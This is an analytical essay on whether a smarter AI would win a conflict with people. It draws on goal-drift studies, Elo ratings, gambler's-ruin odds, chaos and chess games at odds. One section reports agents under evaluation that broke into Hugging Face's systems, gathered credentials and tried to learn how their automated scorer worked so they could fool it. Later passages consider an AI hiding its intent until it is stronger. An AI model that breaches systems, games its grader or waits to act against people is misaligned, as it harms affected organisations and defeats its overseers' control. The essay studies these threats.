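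In tests of models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, most fell short of what their abilities allowed. Each model's shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouragement in the prompt made only a moderate difference. This consistency suggests that goal-directedness is a trait of the model rather than an accident of one test. But because the measure takes the goal from the instructions, it can show that a model is not pursuing that goal, but not whether it is pursuing another one.

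In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Rauno Arike and colleagues gave each agent a goal in its instructions and then put it in situations that pushed it towards a competing one. Every model they tested drifted to some extent, but the best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting. Drift was correlated with a growing tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the text, which suggests that the agents were repeating earlier behaviour rather than choosing a new goal.

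So the intentional stance worked fairly well for these models over one long session, and their errors looked more like lapses than signs of hidden goals. But developers have since replaced all of these models with much more capable ones, and the studies don't show how steadily the newer ones pursue goals.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

An incident in July 2026 provides a test outside the laboratory. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later read the agents' records, including the reasoning the agents wrote out while they worked.

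Writers on AI risk had long expected this broad type of behaviour, in which capable agents with an ordinary goal break rules, deceive people and gather access that might prove useful. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong post about the findings, wrote that people had predicted all this "in the macro", but the reader had made no accurate predictions about how the agents would reason.

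The specific motive was harder to guess. OpenAI explained in its first account, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, that the models had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the test and had looked for secret information that would help them cheat. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she joined the investigation expecting to find that the agents had tried to steal the answer keys.

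She was wrong, because the agents could already produce the answers. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had worked out a general method for this within hours of starting to share information. But they believed the automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had got its answer in a forbidden way, so they wanted to know how the scorer worked in order to fool it. METR concluded that this, not stealing answers, seemed to be the main motive for the attack.

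Cotra was right that the agents' final goal was a passing score, but wrong about what they knew and believed. Dennett had warned that predictions from the intentional stance depend on the agent's information, including its misinformation. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents feared. An observer who knew this, and assumed the agents knew it too, would have expected them to submit their answers and stop.

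As a defence, keeping the answer keys off Hugging Face would have removed the agents' reason to attack it if they had wanted the keys, but it would have made little difference if they wanted to learn about the scorer.

METR also looked for individual agents' motives. It took 100 agents that joined the attack around the hour when the most agents were joining, and had an AI system tag the motives that appeared in their reasoning. An agent could have several.

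| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI system had to choose one primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60 per cent and solutions or records for roughly 30 per cent. METR did not check the tags in detail, and it warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want the records in order to learn about the scorer. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of this analysis and had also supplied about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose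 record it was reading. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the figure of 97 out of 100 for interest in the scorer is high enough that the finding would probably hold even if many tags were wrong.

The agents had three to four reasons each on average, which makes it harder to describe them as pursuing a single goal. METR adds that they often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped that something interesting would turn up. Two-thirds showed an interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, which are useful for many purposes. Instrumental convergence would predict this interest, even though the goal was only to pass a test.

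Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, but some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts at the task, because the results would help the others. They may have cared about the group, since METR found that agents usually shared what they had learned with no clear benefit to themselves. But some volunteers also believed they had already spoiled their own chance of passing. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational". An agent that wants to keep going only for its score has nothing to protect once it thinks the score is lost. As Armstrong and Mindermann would expect, the sacrifice fits both explanations, and the written reasoning contains support for each.

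Knowing the agents' goal would not have been enough to predict the result either. During the week METR examined, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, despite their numbers and skill, and the check they were trying to defeat apparently did not exist.

There is also a risk of reading too much into motives assigned after the event. In Dennett's example, you could claim that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move, but you chose the belief and the desire to fit what you already knew. METR's account is much better than this because it draws on reasoning that the agents wrote at the time, and METR saw no sign that they were trying to disguise it. The account would be more convincing still if METR had used it to predict how the agents would behave under changed conditions, such as knowing that nobody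 would check how they got their answers.

METR could not run that test. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and the investigators could not query. The terms of the investigation also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Several commenters on the LessWrong post complained about these limits and about OpenAI's power to redact the report, although METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. In its own report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It is easier to establish that the agents were not pursuing those goals than to establish what goal they were pursuing.

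## How Elo ratings turn a skill gap into a probability

An amateur who expects to lose to Stockfish can quantify that expectation with Elo ratings. Chess organisations use this system, devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, to turn the gap between two players' ratings into an expected score. This is the average result per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

### From results to ratings

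FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, gives newcomers a rating once they have played at least five games against rated opponents. It averages those opponents' ratings with those of two imaginary 1800-rated players, counts a draw against each imaginary player, and adjusts the average for the newcomer's total score. Someone who scores three points from five games against 1700-rated players starts at 1779.

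From then on, every game changes the rating:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K controls how fast a rating changes. FIDE sets it at 40 for newcomers, 20 for most established players and 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400. A player rated 1500 with a K of 20 has an expected score of 0.24 against an opponent rated 1700. A win adds about 15 points to the weaker player's rating, a draw adds about 5, and a loss subtracts about 5. A player whose rating is too low will keep scoring better than expected, so the rating will rise until the player's results match the expected scores on average.

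The calculation does not depend on how anyone played. A player gains the same number of points for winning with a brilliant sacrifice as for winning because the opponent left a queen undefended.

### The formula

The expected score of the stronger player depends only on the rating gap, D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Rating gap (D) | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's points from 1,000 games |
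|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 360 |
| 200 | 76% | 240 |
| 400 | 91% | 91 |
| 800 | 99% | 10 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 1 |

Each additional 400 points in the rating gap multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. The stronger player is expected to score ten times as much as the weaker one at a gap of 400, and a hundred times as much at a gap of 800.

These gaps also give a rough measure of how much room a game leaves for skill. *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2015) describes László Mérő's idea of counting the steps from beginner to champion, where a player on each step scores about 75 per cent against someone one step below. Chess has about 11 such steps, from a rating of 600 to 2800. Regan puts draughts and backgammon at about 10 and Go above 20, while noughts and crosses would have hardly any.

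### Stockfish against Carlsen

Carlsen's peak rating was 2882. In May 2026, Stockfish 17.1 topped a blitz (fast chess) list from CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess engines, with a rating of 3792. The 910-point gap gives the engine an expected score of 99.5 per cent, so Carlsen could expect about half a point from 100 games.

Someone who doesn't know how a bishop moves could make this forecast with a calculator and the two players' ratings, which are calculated from game results alone. The forecast doesn't require predicting any moves.

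The forecast has a weakness, though, because the two ratings come from different pools of players. FIDE rated Carlsen on games against humans, while CCRL rated Stockfish on games against other engines. As Regan notes, only the differences between ratings have meaning. If CCRL added 300 points to every engine on its list, the forecasts for games between engines would stay the same, but Carlsen's expected score against Stockfish would fall from about five points in 1,000 games to one.

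The choice of list matters almost as much. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 3829 on one list and 4093 on another, each for a variant of chess with shuffled starting positions. CCRL has also warned that two of its lists for ordinary chess are not comparable. So a figure such as 99.5 per cent is much less exact than it looks.

Only games between humans and engines can link the two rating pools, and top players now have little reason to play engines on equal terms. The evidence that engines are far ahead comes partly from games in which the engine plays with a handicap. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11 could play on par with the human champion using a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. That is an estimate, not a match result, but engines have improved considerably since. According to Stockfish's release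 notes, version 19 is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18.

### An expected score is not a chance of winning

The formula gives only an expected score, and since a draw counts as half a point, the same score can come from different results. Half a point per 100 games could mean that Carlsen draws one game in 100 and loses the rest, or that he wins one game in 200 and loses the rest.

*Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) separates wins from draws using more than seven million rated games. A player rated 2500 with the white pieces wins about 69 per cent of games against a player rated 2300, draws 17 per cent and loses 13 per cent. The formula's 76 per cent therefore overstates how often the stronger player wins. Draws also become more common as players improve, from 22 per cent of games where the players' average rating is 1800 to 40 per cent where it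 is 2400.

This is mildly good news for someone who only needs to avoid defeat. If all of the weaker side's points came from draws, its chance of not losing would be twice its expected score. In a conflict with a superintelligence, people might be content with the equivalent of a draw, so predicting that they would not win is a weaker claim than predicting that they would lose. At the largest gaps in the table, the difference hardly matters because even the doubled chance is tiny.

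### Checking the formula against real games

In *The Elo rating system* (2011), the statistician Jeff Sonas compared the formula with the results of 1.54 million chess games from 2007 to 2010. The curve had the right shape, but favourites consistently scored a little less than their ratings implied. When he shrank every rating gap by a sixth, the formula fitted the results very well.

The mismatch later grew. *What's Wrong With the Elo System?* (Sonas, 2020) examined games between players rated in the 1900s and players rated in the 1400s. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) found that among players rated between 1000 and 2000, real differences in strength were only about 60 per cent of what the ratings showed. For the largest gaps, *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) quotes Sonas's count of games between grandmasters rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents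 rated under 2000.

| Rating gap | Period | Formula | Favourites' actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 2007–2010 | 80% | 76% |
| 200 | five years to 2023 | 76% | 68% |
| about 500 | 2017–2019 | about 95% | 86.6% |
| over 600 | 2022–2023 | at least 97% | 96.5% |

Sonas blames the way players enter the system. Many newcomers are children whose first rating is below their real strength. They take points from established players, who then become underrated and take points from others. In March 2024 FIDE responded by raising every rating below 2000, with the largest increases for the lowest-rated players.

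The last row covers only 199 games, so luck could easily account for a point or two. It matters most here because its rating gap is closest to the one between Carlsen and an engine. The underdogs scored seven points in total, although their expected score in the official table, which rounds to whole percentages, was almost zero. In his older and larger sample, Sonas found that favourites scored between 98 and 100 per cent at gaps of 700 to 900 points, and he saw some sign that no player should expect more than 99 per cent.

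These errors do not reverse the forecast that Stockfish would beat Carlsen. In the worst distortion Sonas found, which was among much weaker players, the real gap was only 60 per cent of the rated one. Even with that distortion, Stockfish would still score about 96 per cent against Carlsen. The errors matter more for claims about very small probabilities.

Beyond a gap of about 900 points there are few games to check, so the forecast depends on the shape of the curve. ChessBase India's *The origin and accuracy of Elo rating* explains that Elo first assumed playing strength varies according to the bell-shaped normal distribution. FIDE's official table still follows a curve of that kind. At a gap of 200 points, Elo's original curve and the formula both give the stronger player 76 per cent. At 910 points, the original curve gives the weaker player about one-eighth as many points as the formula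 does, and at 1,200 points roughly one-ninetieth. Both curves fit ordinary games tolerably well, so those games can't show which is right for very large gaps.

As the rating gap grows, the chance of an upset depends more on causes the Elo formula leaves out. titotal's estimate that an amateur would beat Carlsen once in 24,000 games corresponds to a gap of about 1,750 points. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the person playing as Carlsen is an impostor no better than the amateur, the amateur's expected score rises to about 1 in 200, almost all of it from games against the impostor. Anyone who is 99.99 per cent confident that a superintelligence will win has to be at least that confident that the contest is the one they have in mind.

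### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

The formula also assumes that rating gaps add up. If A is 200 points above B and B is 200 above C, A must be 400 above C. This lets anyone forecast a game between players who have never met. The assumption fails in non-transitive contests such as rock, paper, scissors, where each option beats one of the others and loses to the third.

Suppose A takes 76 per cent of the points against B, B takes 76 per cent against C, and C takes 76 per cent against A. If they all play each other equally often, each averages 50 per cent and they end up with equal ratings. The formula then wrongly predicts an even contest for every pair.

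A further problem, described in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) by David Balduzzi and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is that copies of a player can distort everyone's rating. If a copy of C joins the pool in this example, B has two opponents it usually beats, and its rating settles about 90 points above A's. The formula then predicts that B will score 63 per cent against A, but A still scores 76 per cent against B because neither player has changed.

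Balduzzi and colleagues showed how to split a table of results into a part that ratings can represent and a part made of such loops. An Elo rating is a complete description only if the second part is zero. They found a loop in published results for Go programs, involving two stripped-down versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. To correct the forecast for each pairing, they give each player a few extra numbers that describe something like a playing style.

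How much loops should worry a forecaster depends on where they occur. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that many games are shaped like a spinning top. A few strategies at the top beat nearly everything, those at the bottom lose to nearly everything, and loops are common in the wide middle, where there are many ways to be fairly good. The researchers found this pattern in samples of strategies from several games, including noughts and crosses and the video game StarCraft II.

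If the pattern holds generally, a player far above everyone else is less vulnerable to an opponent with an awkward style, which supports the amateur's pessimism. But the pattern describes the best strategies a game allows, and a program can be far better than any human without being near that limit. Amateurs have beaten a Go program rated much higher than any human, by playing in a way its usual opponents did not.

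### How much a few good moves are worth

A single rating also doesn't show that some moves matter much more than others. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, studied cheating in chess by having Stockfish play itself with both sides set to a rating of 1500, roughly the level of a human past the beginner stage. A helper, Stockfish at its maximum setting of 3190, could choose a limited number of White's moves. Keren averaged each result over a million games.

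With no help, White scored 0.515 per game, slightly more than half because White moves first. One helper move at a random point made no difference, and even five random ones raised the score only to 0.585. When the helper chose when to step in, one move raised the score to 0.705 and two raised it to 0.822. With four moves, timed by a simpler rule, White scored 0.907. Under the Elo formula, a player would need to be rated almost 400 points above the opponent to score that much, although a 1500-rated player made nearly all of White's moves.

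The helper decided when to step in by comparing its estimate of how much its move would improve the final result with what it could expect to gain by waiting. Keren thinks humans would benefit less, since they are worse than engines at turning an advantage into a win. His rough estimate for a human with one well-timed engine move is 0.63.

The study suggests that an AI could gain a large advantage without being better than people at everything, if it were much better at a few decisions that settled the outcome. It also suggests that people who could consult a strong AI only occasionally might still gain a lot from it. In the experiment, however, the strong engine decided when to step in. A weak player who had to recognise the critical moment alone would probably do worse, though Keren did not test this. The opponent was also another 1500-rated player, so the scores don't show how much a few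 moves from an engine would help against Stockfish at full strength.

### Why nobody can rate a superintelligence

A reliable rating requires many games. Regan remarks that 100 games in a year is a lot for a chess player but little data compared with an opinion poll, which commonly needs about 1,200 answers. CCRL's blitz list is based on almost two million games. Humans have played no games against a superintelligence, and if the first serious contest ended in human extinction, no one could use the result to update the ratings.

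A record of contests with weaker AI systems would help only a little. Children in Sonas's data often play better than their ratings because the ratings reflect their earlier play, and the record of an AI that improved quickly would be out of date in the same way.

The games also have to be played under the same rules. In chess, those rules fix four of the argument's five premises, so the rating gap only has to measure the fifth, skill. In a conflict between humans and an AI, all five could vary at once. Saying that a superintelligence would be 1,000 points above humanity uses the Elo scale as a metaphor, since there are no games from which to calculate D. Even an accurate D would not account for how many data centres, soldiers and power stations each side had at the start.

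## When a result is easier to predict than the path to it

Nobody can rate a superintelligence from its games against humans, but a forecaster can still ask how much skill would affect the outcome of a contest between them. The premise about room is that skill can decide that contest. Skill decides chess and has no effect on a fair coin toss, and most real contests fall somewhere in between.

### Ice, roulette and the weather

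A casino cannot predict where the ball will land on a roulette wheel, but it can closely forecast its yearly profit. An American wheel has 38 pockets, of which 18 are red. When a player bets $10 on red, the casino has a 20 in 38 chance of winning and gains about 53 cents per bet on average. On a single bet, it has a 47 per cent chance of losing money. After 100 such bets, the chance that it has lost money overall is about 27 per cent, and after 10,000 it is less than one in ten million. If the casino takes a million of these bets in a year, it should make about $526,000, and in 19 years out of 20 its profit will be within $20,000 of that.

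Ice melting in hot water is predictable for a similar reason. Each molecule moves unpredictably, but a ten-gram cube contains more than 300 billion trillion of them, and the average over so many hardly varies.

Averaging fails when small differences grow instead of cancelling out. Physicists call such systems chaotic, and *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the weather as the classic example. Any error in measuring today's atmosphere grows exponentially, and after about ten days weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local climate. The statistics remain predictable, though. Nobody knows whether it will rain in London on 14 July next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

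The economist Friedrich Hayek drew a similar distinction in his 1964 essay *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*. He argued that in subjects such as biology and economics, too many facts matter for anyone to collect them all, so a theory can often predict only a general pattern and not particular events. The theory of evolution, for example, doesn't predict which species will appear next, but it rules out horses suddenly giving birth to winged foals. *Hayek's The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, a commentary from about fifty years later, calls the essay "precocious and far-sighted".

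Like one of Hayek's patterns, a prediction of the outcome leaves out the particulars. But people usually check a pattern against many cases, such as all the days in July, and humanity might face a hostile superintelligence only once. The forecast that the smarter side would win is fairly safe if that one conflict would consist of many small contests, as a casino's year consists of many spins. It is less safe if one stroke of luck could settle the conflict.

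Several conditions make it easier to forecast an end than the way there:

- Many routes lead to the same end.
- The agent notices its errors and corrects them on the way.
- Small advantages add up over many rounds.
- Chance and hidden information play a limited part.
- The rules stay fixed.

A process doesn't need to meet all of these conditions. Ice, for example, melts without correcting any errors. An agent in a war or a chess game needs to meet more of them, because most of the paths open to it don't lead to victory. Even the casino's forecast depends on the rules staying fixed, because it doesn't account for a government banning gambling or a player tampering with the wheel.

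### Correcting errors instead of predicting them

Chaos limits how far ahead any mind can predict. The research group AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold at every collision. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk. Measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces.

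Now suppose the agent can measure the ball's position to within a millimetre and nudge it after each bounce. Its error never grows much beyond five millimetres before the next correction, even though it could not predict where an untouched ball would be three bounces later. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You can't predict a game of pinball* points out more generally that better control reduces the need for accurate long-range forecasts. The friend driving to the airport in Yudkowsky's example can also correct along the way. If a road is closed, the driver sees it, takes another and loses a few minutes.

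*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that people can sometimes eliminate the chaos. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, swings chaotically, but vibrating it fast enough holds it upright. The post mainly objects that arguments from chaos prove too much, because if chaos prevented planning, humans couldn't plan either. Chaos could stop a superintelligence from outwitting us only if it covered almost everything humans haven't already learned to predict, which would also rule out most future human progress.

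This is a good reply to anyone who thinks chaos makes superintelligence harmless, but Heninger and Johnson make a weaker claim. They accept that many tasks probably leave ample room to improve on human ability, and argue only that some have a low ceiling. Predicting people may be one of these. If chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to control a person precisely over a long period.

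Unlike prediction, control also requires an agent to see errors and correct them before they grow too large, as a pinball player does with flippers. An AI whose plan depends on how a government reacts next month would need some way to learn of the reaction and respond to it. Its ability to correct errors therefore depends partly on its access, which belongs to the premise about position.

### A betting model of skill and position

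A simple betting game shows how small advantages add up. Two sides bet one unit a round until one of them is broke. The better side wins each round with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p. It starts with i units, and the two sides have N units between them. Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, proves that, if p and q differ:

chance of winning everything = (1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N)

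In a fair game, the chance is just i/N, the side's share of the money.

The proof uses the possible results of the next round. From any fortune, the side's chance of winning everything is p times its chance with one more unit, plus q times its chance with one unit fewer. Each additional starting unit therefore raises that chance by only q/p times as much as the one before. For a side that wins 70 per cent of rounds, the first unit adds 57 percentage points, the second about 24 and the third about 10.

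| Better side's chance per round | Starting with 10 units against 10 | Starting with 2 units against 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no advantage) | 50% | 10% |
| 55% | 88% | 34% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99% |

When both players start with equal stakes, a slight advantage in each round is enough to predict the winner fairly confidently. If one player has a 55 per cent chance of winning each round, every round is close to a coin toss and an average game lasts about 76 rounds. You therefore have about 76 bits of uncertainty about the sequence of wins and losses, but only about half a bit about who ends up with the money.

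From the poor start, the same advantage leaves the better side more likely to lose than to win. It needs to win about 59 per cent of rounds to have an even chance overall. Two people who disagree only about whether a superintelligence would be slightly or much better than its opponents at each step could therefore reach opposite forecasts.

The size of the richer side's fortune hardly matters. If the opponent had unlimited money instead of 18 units, the better side's chance of never going broke from 2 units would be 33 per cent if it wins 55 per cent of rounds, and still 82 per cent if it wins 70 per cent. The number of early losses the better side can survive matters much more. When it wins 70 per cent of rounds, about half of its failures come from losing the first two.

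The size of the bets matters a great deal. If the side with 2 units wins 55 per cent of rounds, cutting the bet from one unit to a tenth of a unit raises its chance of winning everything from 34 to 98 per cent, because it can lose many more rounds before running out. Larger bets have the opposite effect. If both sides have 10 units and stake everything on one round, the weaker side's chance rises from 12 to 45 per cent. The stronger player should therefore prefer a long contest with small bets, and the weaker player a single large bet.

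The model simplifies real conflict in ways that favour different sides. It gives the more skilled side the same chance in every round however few resources it has, whereas an army of two facing eighteen would probably do worse in each fight. This makes that side look stronger than it would be. The model also has both sides start fighting at once. In reality, an AI with few resources might behave well until it had more, and people who noticed it early might stop it before then.

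### A superhuman player that cannot see the whole board

The most useful recent evidence on hidden information comes from the online strategy game Generals.io. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent by having it play against itself for seven days on four graphics chips, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost.

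In Generals.io, two players move armies around a grid, and each tries to capture the other's base. A player sees only the cells it owns and the ones next to them, although a public scoreboard shows how much land and how many troops each side has. Both players move simultaneously every half second. Chance affects only the starting map. Early gains grow because captured land produces more troops.

Over two months, the agent came first in all ten weekly rankings. It won 82.5 per cent of its 1,147 rated games, and 70 per cent of those against humans rated 100 or more. It won 189 games to 67 against the player the game's community regards as the best ever, and 32 to 18 against another leading player. Even against humans rated below 80, it lost about one game in nine.

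The formula gives Stockfish an expected score of about 99.5 per cent against Carlsen. Part of the difference between this and the Generals.io agent's results may come from a smaller gap in skill rather than from hidden information. Chess has no hidden information, yet Deep Blue beat Kasparov by only 3½ games to 2½ in 1997, and later engines moved much further ahead of human players. The Generals.io agent is small enough to run on a laptop, and a stronger one would probably lose less often.

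A skilled player can also infer some of what the fog hides. Straka and colleagues examined one component of the agent's neural network that seemed to track the opponent's base. In games the agent played against itself, after the armies had met but before the base was visible, this component pointed to the right area or one next to it 79 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for a random guess. They caution that this doesn't show the agent's choices depend on the component.

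A one-in-four chance of losing each game matters less when the agent can lose some games and still win overall. If its chance of beating the best human stayed at 74 per cent, it would win a majority of 11 games about 96 per cent of the time. If it had to win five games in a row, its chance would be only about 22 per cent. An AI that could recover from failed attempts would be in the first situation, and one that people could shut down after a single failure would be closer to the second.

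### Rich domains

All of these games have a fixed list of moves. Arbital's entry *Rich domain* covers settings where nobody can write such a list. It calls a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that it has too many strategies, too irregularly arranged, for humans to find all the best ones, and that humans don't know enough about how it works to easily prove that a given event is impossible.

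The entry's examples run from noughts and crosses, through chess and Go, to the human brain, the internet and the whole world. The first example is the logical version of noughts and crosses, in which only the marks on the grid exist. A game in a real room, where a player can also distract, bribe or drug the opponent, comes after Go. Yudkowsky imagines a machine built only to draw on the grid that turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

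The radio example has a real precedent. Researchers once used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and error, to produce a circuit that would act as a clock. The resulting circuit worked as a radio and picked up a signal from outside. The algorithm was not clever in any ordinary sense, so it doesn't take a superintelligence to find uses for a physical device that its designers didn't list.

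Yudkowsky goes further and describes strategies that the weaker side would not understand even if it saw them. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might think of bringing water from the river. They would not understand a sketch of an air conditioner, because they would not know the physics that explains why it works.

Skill may not decide the outcome even in a rich domain. The weather is too large and irregular for anyone to work through, and a smarter agent could forecast it only slightly further ahead. Skill matters only if better strategies exist and the agent can find them and carry them out. Humans can't rule out a winning strategy in a rich domain, but that doesn't mean there is one.

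The entry advises people building advanced AI to flag every assumption that the AI's options are limited, since a smarter agent might find even the smallest loophole. That is sensible when a mistake could be disastrous. A forecaster has the harder job of estimating probabilities, and "we can't rule it out" is consistent with both 1 per cent and 99 per cent.

### Contests that skill cannot decide

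Heninger and Johnson point out that a task can leave little room to do better than humans because it is too hard for anyone or because it is too easy. Noughts and crosses is too easy, with only 255,168 possible games, so a careful child can draw against any machine.

In some chess endings, too, a stronger player can't change the result. Computers have worked out the result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings, and stored the right moves in tables. An amateur who starts from a winning position and can consult the tables will beat any opponent. Some drawn endings are simple enough to hold without the tables. A beginner can draw against Stockfish if Stockfish has only a king and a pawn on the edge of the board and the beginner's king reaches the corner in front of the pawn.

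In these cases, people can predict the result because someone has checked every possible reply. Cryptographers can sometimes get the same assurance from a proof. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s that the one-time pad, an old encryption method, is secure against an attacker with unlimited intelligence. The sender combines the message with a random key of the same length, which only the sender and receiver have and never reuse.

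Suppose an enemy intercepts six scrambled letters. Exactly one key would turn them into ATTACK, and exactly one would turn them into DEFEND. Every key was equally likely, so the letters give even a superintelligence no reason to favour either message. Nobody has to predict what the attacker will try, because this argument covers everything it could do with the letters.

Most everyday encryption is weaker than a one-time pad. It uses short keys, and its security depends on the unproven assumption that no fast method of breaking it exists. Even a one-time pad protects only the message. An attacker could steal the key, deceive the person who holds it or read the message over the receiver's shoulder. Security proofs are valuable because they can rule out particular attacks by a smarter adversary, but the adversary can then target the people and machines involved, about which nobody can prove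 much.

### Which kind of contest a real conflict would be

Critics of the argument think that real conflicts leave much less room for skill than chess. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in slides that the World Bank published, divides the limits on human ability into three types. In chess, people are limited by how much they can compute. In writing, the limits are intrinsic to the task, and in medical research they come from missing knowledge. He argues that most tasks aren't like chess. On this view, an AI that computes faster than any human would have a large advantage only in tasks where people are limited by computation.

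Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that long-term plans depend on predictions, so if the world is hard to predict, planning much further ahead than humans do brings diminishing returns. They also point out, as Understanding AI's essay does, that people in a real conflict could use other AI systems.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to an essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, warns that their view may age as badly as the old belief that chess was a game of intuition that machines would not master. It is hard to know that a limit is intrinsic until something much more capable has tried to exceed it. The reply also argues that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions, about forecasting and persuasion, have already failed or soon will.

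Defenders of the argument can add that some restrictions in chess help the weaker side and are absent from real conflicts. Chess players take turns, so an engine that thinks a million times faster than its opponent still gets only one move for each of theirs. An AI in the world could take many actions while people were still discussing the first. More rounds with small stakes would help it, as they help the better side in the betting model. The AI's advantage would shrink wherever it had to wait for something slow, such as running a laboratory experiment or building a factory.

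The critics' strongest objection seems to be that no amount of thought can replace a fact that nobody has observed. But this limits both sides, and the advantage depends on which side would learn faster. Chaos is a weaker objection, because an agent that can watch and adjust doesn't need to see far ahead.

A real conflict might also mix defences that no attacker could break, events that nobody could predict, and negotiations, frauds and computer intrusions in which skill counted heavily. The smarter side would try to fight where its skill helped most, which gives it an advantage because defenders have to protect every route. But winning on one route isn't the same as winning the conflict. An AI that could break into any computer would still need to turn that access into control over power stations, factories and armies, and people would have a chance to notice at each step.

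## Chess engines that start with missing pieces

An AI that turned against people would probably start with far fewer resources than they have, so the premise about position depends on how large a disadvantage greater skill can overcome. An old way to measure this in chess is a game at odds, in which the stronger player removes one or more of their own pieces before the first move. Such games were common in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when people often played for money and strong players had to attract weaker opponents.

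### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal worked out his chances against Carlsen as background to an experiment with odds. He puts his own rating at about 1100, which is 1,100 points below a typical master. On equal terms, that gave him one chance in 1.3 million of beating Stockfish 14. He then removed pieces from Stockfish's side and played its strongest setting on Lichess, a free chess website, with the engine thinking for one second per move.

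| Stockfish starts without | titotal's extra material | Games titotal won | Rating needed to do as well on equal terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its queen | 30% | 9 out of 10 | about 3900 |
| Both bishops | 18% | about half | about 3550 |
| A rook | 14% | about 2% | about 2750 |
| A knight | 8% | none | – |

The second column uses the conventional values of the pieces: 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Each side normally starts with 39 points.

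With an extra queen, titotal beat Stockfish by avoiding gross mistakes and trading pieces whenever he could. He began with 39 points of material against 30. Once both sides had lost their bishops and knights, he had 27 against 18, so his lead had grown from 30 to 50 per cent. Trades also left Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps with.

When titotal played Stockfish with extra pieces, how soon he could use them mattered more than how many points they were worth. An extra rook is worth only one point less than two extra bishops, but with the rook he lost about 20 games before he managed a draw, and needed about 30 more to get a win. A rook starts in the corner behind its own pawns and usually does little until late in the game. He was in effect playing the opening on equal terms, and by the time his rook could move freely he had usually lost most of his lead.

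The figures are rough. The result with two bishops comes from a handful of games, and the 2 per cent from a single win.

titotal used the experiment to answer Miles, who had said that there was no point in going into the details of a fight with a superintelligence because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". The same reasoning, titotal replies, would make it obvious that Stockfish beats him without its queen, and it doesn't. At some level of disadvantage the task becomes too hard for any amount of intelligence.

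He admits he does not know what the equivalent of a queen would be in a war with an AI. Having 30 per cent more people would fall far short, because generals have beaten armies far larger than their own. Secrets, new technology and betrayal would also favour the smarter side. But an AI that people caught early might face all the world's armies while still depending on humans for its electricity.

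This is a sound objection to any argument that goes straight from superior skill to victory. But the experiment was a flawed way to estimate how much material is enough, because Stockfish was the wrong opponent. The post *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* describes a player rated 1300 who also beat a modern Stockfish at queen odds. Its author suspected that Stockfish lost because it tried to play a normal game, and that an engine trained to play with missing pieces "would stomp me".

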